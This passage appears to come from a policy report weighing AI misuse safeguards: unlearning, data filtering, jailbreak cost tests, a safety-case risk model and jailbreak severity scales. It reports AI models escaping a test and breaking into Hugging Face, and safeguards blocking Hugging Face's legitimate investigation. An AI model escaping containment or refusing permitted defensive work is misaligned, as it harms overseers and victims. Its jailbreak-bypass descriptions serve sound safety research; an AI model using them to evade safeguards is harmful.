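Both problems would be easier to solve if developers could remove the dangerous skill itself, by filtering the training data or by making a trained model unlearn it. Either method would protect even an open-weight model, where a classifier is useless.

Unlearning looked promising at first. Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested a method on a small open model, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one percentage point, but its scores in related subjects such as introductory virology fell much more.

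Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, took a model treated with the same method and retrained it on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material. The model recovered most of its hazardous ability. This kind of unlearning had made the knowledge hard to reach without deleting it, much as refusal training does.

Filtering the training data holds up better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, without documents on biological threats, and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about such threats, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Anthropic also tried filtering in 2025, with a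 much weaker effect, cutting a model's accuracy above random guessing on questions about weapons by about a third.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the missing information if a user supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker with the right scientific papers could get help from a model that had never been trained on them. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a far more capable model may work out much of what the filter removed.

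Filtering has an even more basic problem with hacking. If Lambert is right that hacking ability comes mostly from being very good at code, a developer would have to remove the programming skill that customers pay for. Virology is easier to separate from a model's other knowledge, but removing it would hurt vaccine researchers, whom the buffer is meant to help.

Filtering training data might work better for the fallback than for the frontier model. A developer could send risky biology requests to a capable model that had never learned virology, and that model could then improve at everything else without becoming more dangerous. The handover would need care, because the fallback would also receive any dangerous material the user had pasted into the conversation.

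### Whether safeguards make defenders complacent

A safeguard that works may remove the incentive to prepare. If the newest models seem to be under control, a hospital board can put off replacing its old systems, and a government can think that regulating a few AI companies has dealt with the problem. By the earlier formula, if a five-month delay leads the hospital to finish two months later, the net gain is only three months. If the hospital finishes more than five months later, the safeguard has made things worse.

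Aspen Digital comes close to this objection in its account of US policy, which says the government put restricting models ahead of helping the organisations that run critical infrastructure. Officials set up a voluntary review of new models and temporarily banned exports of Fable 5, and members of Congress proposed bills that would let the government shut models down. But the executive order that created the review also led to new rules on which flaws federal agencies must fix first, and to a national clearinghouse for reported flaws. Aspen Digital thinks the help was too small, but it doesn't show that the restrictions were the reason.

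The strongest evidence against safeguards here shows them obstructing defenders rather than making them complacent. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked its requests. It had to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead. When a safeguard stops a victim from investigating a break-in, defenders lose some of the time it was supposed to gain them. Trusted access can prevent this, but only for organisations that enrol before they need it.

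Defenders of safeguards reply that without them there would have been no time to prepare. Mozilla repaired its 271 flaws before the public, including attackers, could use any Mythos-class model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, Mozilla would have been repairing those flaws while attackers could use the same model to find them. In June, while the most capable models were still restricted, the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies warned company boards to act within months. The warning shows that people can feel urgency about a danger before it has fully arrived.

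The complacency objection is weak for open-source software, because maintainers are short of time rather than motivation, and more attacks wouldn't give them more time. It is stronger for governments and large companies, which have money to spend on defence but often wait for a disaster before spending it. Nobody has measured how much a safeguard changes their behaviour, and doing so would be hard because we can't observe how they would have acted if Anthropic had released the model unprotected.

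AI developers could also tie their safeguards more closely to the progress of repairs. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. It launched Fable 5 eighteen days later, after judging its classifiers ready. At the May count, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. In September, while the backlog was still growing, Anthropic let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for flaws, which helps both maintainers and attackers. Anthropic may have been right both times, because open models were about to offer similar help. But it chose both dates based on its own safeguards and rival models, without giving maintainers a say.

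## What evidence would tell the positions apart

A company would need several numbers that nobody has published to settle a release date based on evidence. But critics and defenders of routing make different predictions, and most of these are testable.

### Six predictions

Neither side has published forecasts in this form, so the expectations below are inferences from their arguments.

| Quantity | If routing only delays harm | If routing keeps risk acceptable | Known by December 2026 |
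|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per serious bypass | Stop rising, or fall as attackers automate the search | Keep rising with each model generation | Rose from minutes to about seven hours in AISI's tests; no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of bounty work |
| Time from bypass to repair | Weeks, with a new variant soon after each fix | Days, too short for attacks at scale | One well-documented case: 18 days, with the model offline |
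| Lag of unrestricted models on dangerous tasks | Short and shrinking, in biology as well as hacking | Long enough for defenders to make repairs | Four to seven months in hacking; no measurement in biology |
| What blocked attackers do next | Switch models, or reword the request until it works | Often give up or make do with weaker help | No measurement |
| False positives at a fixed catch rate | Stay high, because honest and hostile requests look alike | Fall each time the developer retrains the classifier | Blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2; Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust |
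| Defences built during the delay | Flaws pile up faster than fixes | Defenders repair the most important software in time | Maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported open-source flaws by November |

Testers' hours are hard to compare when each tester attacks a different model in a different way. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same search for jailbreaks on four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes how the search combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those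 two above $14,200 by this method.

Both sides can use this result. It supports the defenders' claim that good engineering makes bypass expensive. But it also means that an attacker whom Fable 5 blocks can switch to Grok, if Grok is capable enough for the task, and bypass its safeguards for the price of a restaurant meal.

Known techniques are also an easier test than a determined expert. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's search. In April, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, within six hours, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). These results don't show how much OpenAI improved its safeguards between the two models, because the attackers and their methods differed. A useful series of tests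 would have the same team spend the same number of hours on every new release.

Repair time also depends on what counts as a repair. A defender would consider the June bypass of Fable 5 repaired once the new classifier blocked the reported technique, but a critic would not consider it repaired until close variants failed too.

Anthropic has largely conceded the critics' point about the lag in hacking. Five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, the company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had arrived without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. These results suggest that an attacker may not need to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards to misuse the model.

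### A safety case for safeguards

To judge whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer needs to know how many attackers would spend the time or money it takes to get past the safeguards, as well as how much it takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

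The developer first asks specialists to write a set of requests that covers one path to disaster, such as making a dangerous pathogen. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how long each success takes. The red team can reword or split requests and start with the easiest ones. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

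Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total whenever the system would have banned the tester. The developer also retrains the safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it retrains them sooner if a tester gets three answers, because experts in the scenario judge that a novice can't use more than three a day.

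Next, the developer converts the time into expected harm with what the paper calls an uplift model. The yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying. The developer calculates R for a world without its model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

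Safeguards reduce R by making everything take longer. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days from an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

The paper considers novice attackers with less than $30,000 and counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. At three useful answers a day, a project that needs 90 answers takes 30 days. The remaining numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds 45 days. Suppose also that 100 people make an attempt each year, that anyone who gets all 90 answers has a 1% chance of success, and that each success does $100 million of damage.

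| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 180 | 2 | 0.02 | $2 million |
| Protected model | 75 | 10 | 0.10 | $10 million |
| Unprotected model | 30 | 40 | 0.40 | $40 million |

The protected model adds $8 million of harm a year and the unprotected one $38 million. If the developer's limit is $10 million, it can release the model with safeguards but not without them. But if the experts misjudged the attackers' patience, and 20 attackers rather than 10 would persist for 75 days, the protected model adds $18 million and the developer should withhold it, even though the classifier is just as hard to bypass.

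### Which inputs are guesses

The red team measures only E(r), and the developer still has to extrapolate from the testers' hours. Capability tests help estimate Q and the unprotected model's p(t). Experts have to use their judgement to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances of success without the model. Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They recommend choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms.

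Two publications from the Centre for the Governance of AI try to estimate such numbers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases, expert opinion and forecasting to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, that chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* relies partly on a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters, who expected total yearly damage from worms to rise two- to fivefold if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. These are serious attempts, but the estimates are so uncertain that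 a developer who multiplies a red-team result by them loses most of its precision, even if that result was measured to the nearest hour.

FAR.AI's search for a way into Fable 5 failed, but it had cost less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues think a novice could afford. That also makes the result look less reassuring, although a novice would probably spend the money less skilfully than FAR.AI did.

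### What monitoring can and can't catch

After release, many more people look for jailbreaks, so the developer in the safety case keeps testing. Its red team searches the internet for jailbreaks, and the developer buys them on the black market if a novice could afford them. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, one of the organisations behind the paper, calls this "a continuous signal of risk". If the developer expects the risk to exceed its limit within a month, it has to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

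Clymer and colleagues say they chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, but they tested it in a simulation. In the simulation, novices start their projects at random times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The yearly risk crosses the limit three months later, because people still need time to carry out their projects. A developer that reacts within a month therefore has two months to spare. Anthropic's 18-day repair in June would have met the one-month deadline.

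For hacking, this margin could disappear. The paper concedes that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone do large-scale harm within days, and it leaves such attacks as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. That seems optimistic if the jailbreak spreads on social media.

Monitoring tests only part of the estimate. It can show that a bypass has become easier, if a tester or an informant finds the bypass, but not that twice as many people are attempting attacks as the experts assumed. The safety case also covers only novices, and the developer must separately show that the model doesn't add too much risk in any other way. Anthropic would need another argument for state biological weapons programmes, which it worries about.

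### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A full safety case takes months, but a company that receives a report of a new jailbreak has to decide quickly how serious it is. In June, Anthropic and the US government had no common way to describe the severity of the Amazon bypass. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes.

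| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with existing tools | The model gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | A skilled user has to do much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

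Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks (CJS-4) and a textbook attack on a database (CJS-0).

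Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 overall. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the logging flaw in December 2021 would get a serious rating. One that did the same today would get CJS-0, because the tools the model is compared with have improved.

This is a sensible way to set priorities, because blocking something attackers can get from any search engine wastes a developer's time. Defenders also benefit when a capability spreads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that today's advanced capability may become routine defensive practice.

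After 2021, tools became able to find the Log4Shell flaw, which lowers the score, and many organisations repaired it, which reduced the danger. But the score can fall without the danger falling. Suppose a jailbreak gets Fable 5 to build exploits exactly as well as GLM-5.3. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the jailbreak would have given attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Afterwards its capability gain would be close to zero, even if nobody had repaired any systems. The lower score would correctly reflect how much the jailbreak adds, but it wouldn't be evidence of safety.

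Clymer and colleagues' calculation has the same property, because it subtracts the risk that would exist anyway. In the invented example, suppose someone releases an open model that cuts the time needed for an attack to 60 days, and 15 of the 100 attackers persist that long. They switch to the open model, and expected damage rises from $10 million to $15 million a year. The protected model's contribution falls from $8 million to zero.

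The choice of baseline also affects Anthropic's reputation. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models matched what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5 in June. If those tests are right, the bypass that led to the model being taken off the market added no capability and would have been rated CJS-0. That rating may be right, but it relies on Anthropic's own tests and on a scale Anthropic proposed after running them.

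Scoring each jailbreak twice would avoid much of the confusion. One score would compare the jailbreak with the tools available today, and the other with a fixed set, such as the tools available when the model came out. If the first score fell while the second stayed high, that would show that the danger had spread to other tools.

### The industry's revision

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, and Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind among its other members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

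The new version grades the same four qualities from zero to three and groups them under severity and likelihood. The top grade for capability gain now describes a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. Capability gain also now sets upper and lower limits on the final rating, so a jailbreak that adds little can't score highly just because it is easy to find.

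The Forum kept the moving baseline, so a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic gets zero for capability gain if criminals already sell that service. The Forum adds that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through its ordinary policies. This caveat is an improvement because it makes a low rating harder to cite as evidence that a jailbreak is harmless.

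0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors whose models are vulnerable, so a technique earns 0.5 points for working on one vendor out of five and 2.5 for working on all five. On Anthropic's scale, by contrast, equally good help from four other vendors would tend to lower the capability gain. Anthropic's scale is more useful to a developer deciding whether its own model adds danger, and 0DIN's is more useful for finding out how widespread a weakness is.

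### What outsiders can't see

Most public evidence about attackers concerns people who were caught. Anthropic's largest published collection covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the collection includes only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail. Two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

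Anthropic interprets that rise as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, and a critic could too, but Anthropic may instead have become better at catching serious attackers. Outsiders would need to know how many attackers it missed to tell which explanation is right. The data also end before Fable 5 came out, so they contain no evidence about its classifiers.

Anthropic could estimate how many malicious accounts it missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. It found the known accounts through both automated safeguards and human investigations. Suppose the automated systems find 100 malicious accounts, investigators working independently find 60, and 30 appear on both lists. The automated systems caught half of the accounts that investigators found, so they probably catch about half of all malicious accounts, which puts the total at about 200. The two methods together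 found 130, so they missed about 70. The true number is probably higher, because attackers who evade one method will often evade the other. Even a rough minimum would be much more informative than a count of bans.

Outsiders know even less about what attackers do after a block. FAR.AI points out that attackers can move to another model, but its test didn't measure how many do. A developer can't follow a banned user to a competitor's service, but several developers together could check whether the same malware, stolen keys or servers turn up at another company within a month of a ban, and publish the totals. This would still miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model on their own computer.

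Researchers could partly test whether the classifier stops attackers by paying hackers to break into a test network with any tools they liked, including Fable 5. They would record who gave up after a block, who switched to another model and who got in. Unlike criminals, paid volunteers would have no reason to fear arrest. But if nearly all of them switched and succeeded within an hour, it would be hard to argue that the classifier had stopped much.

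### What independent testers could publish

A classifier that blocks fewer requests has improved only if it still catches as many harmful ones. To check this, a tester could prepare a secret set of harmful and legitimate requests, and the developer could set the old and new classifiers to catch 95% of the harmful ones. If the old classifier blocked 6% of the legitimate requests and the new one blocked 3%, the classifier would have improved. If both blocked 6%, any drop in complaints would have come from a looser setting. The developer would have to cooperate, because outsiders can see whether a request was flagged but not how close it came to the threshold.

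Some independent measurement already exists. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks and published the underlying results. It says it funds the tests itself and has full control over the findings, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in these tests. Testers should therefore publish success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, because a single average doesn't show how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

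FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard for safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use. That makes it hard for a company to call the standard unrealistic, but a model can meet it and still be vulnerable to a new kind of attack.

Testers could also keep a public record of repairs, with the date of each report, the first countermeasure, and the day an outsider could no longer get a variant to work. They can withhold the attack until the fix is in place. An article in AI Frontiers argues that developers must first give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find. The article shares an author with FAR.AI's tests, and that author has an interest in better access, but what happened with Fable 5 supports the point. Amazon took its findings to senior officials, and within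 a day the dispute was about export controls.

Secrecy is a problem for all of this work. If testers publish their requests, developers can train on them and attackers can learn from them, but if the requests stay secret, nobody else can check whether those labeled "harmful" really were. Letting a second testing group inspect the requests in confidence would be a reasonable compromise.

### Disagreements that data would leave open

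Even perfect records of past attacks would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. In the bioterrorism estimate above, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic is 0.15% without AI's added help and 1.0% with it. Five years without such an epidemic would be 99% likely at the lower rate and 95% likely at the higher one, so that record would barely help distinguish the two rates. It would take about 270 years without one for the evidence to favour the lower rate by ten to one. Critics and defenders will have to rely on tests and models to argue about biological risk, because waiting for enough real cases to settle the question would be unacceptable.

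Other disagreements are about values. In the base-rate example above, a narrower classifier spared about 2,700 honest sessions for each additional attacker it missed. Two people can accept those numbers and still disagree about whether the trade is worth it, especially if one of them is a vaccine researcher whose requests keep getting routed to Opus. They can also disagree about whether a company should answer only for the danger its own model adds, or should hold back when the total danger is already high.

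Red-team results can't show how much expected damage is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and said that deciding on acceptable trade-offs requires public debate. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer sets the limit on expected damage. The protected model in their worked example adds $8 million of expected damage a year, so the company could sell it under a limit of $10 million but not $5 million.
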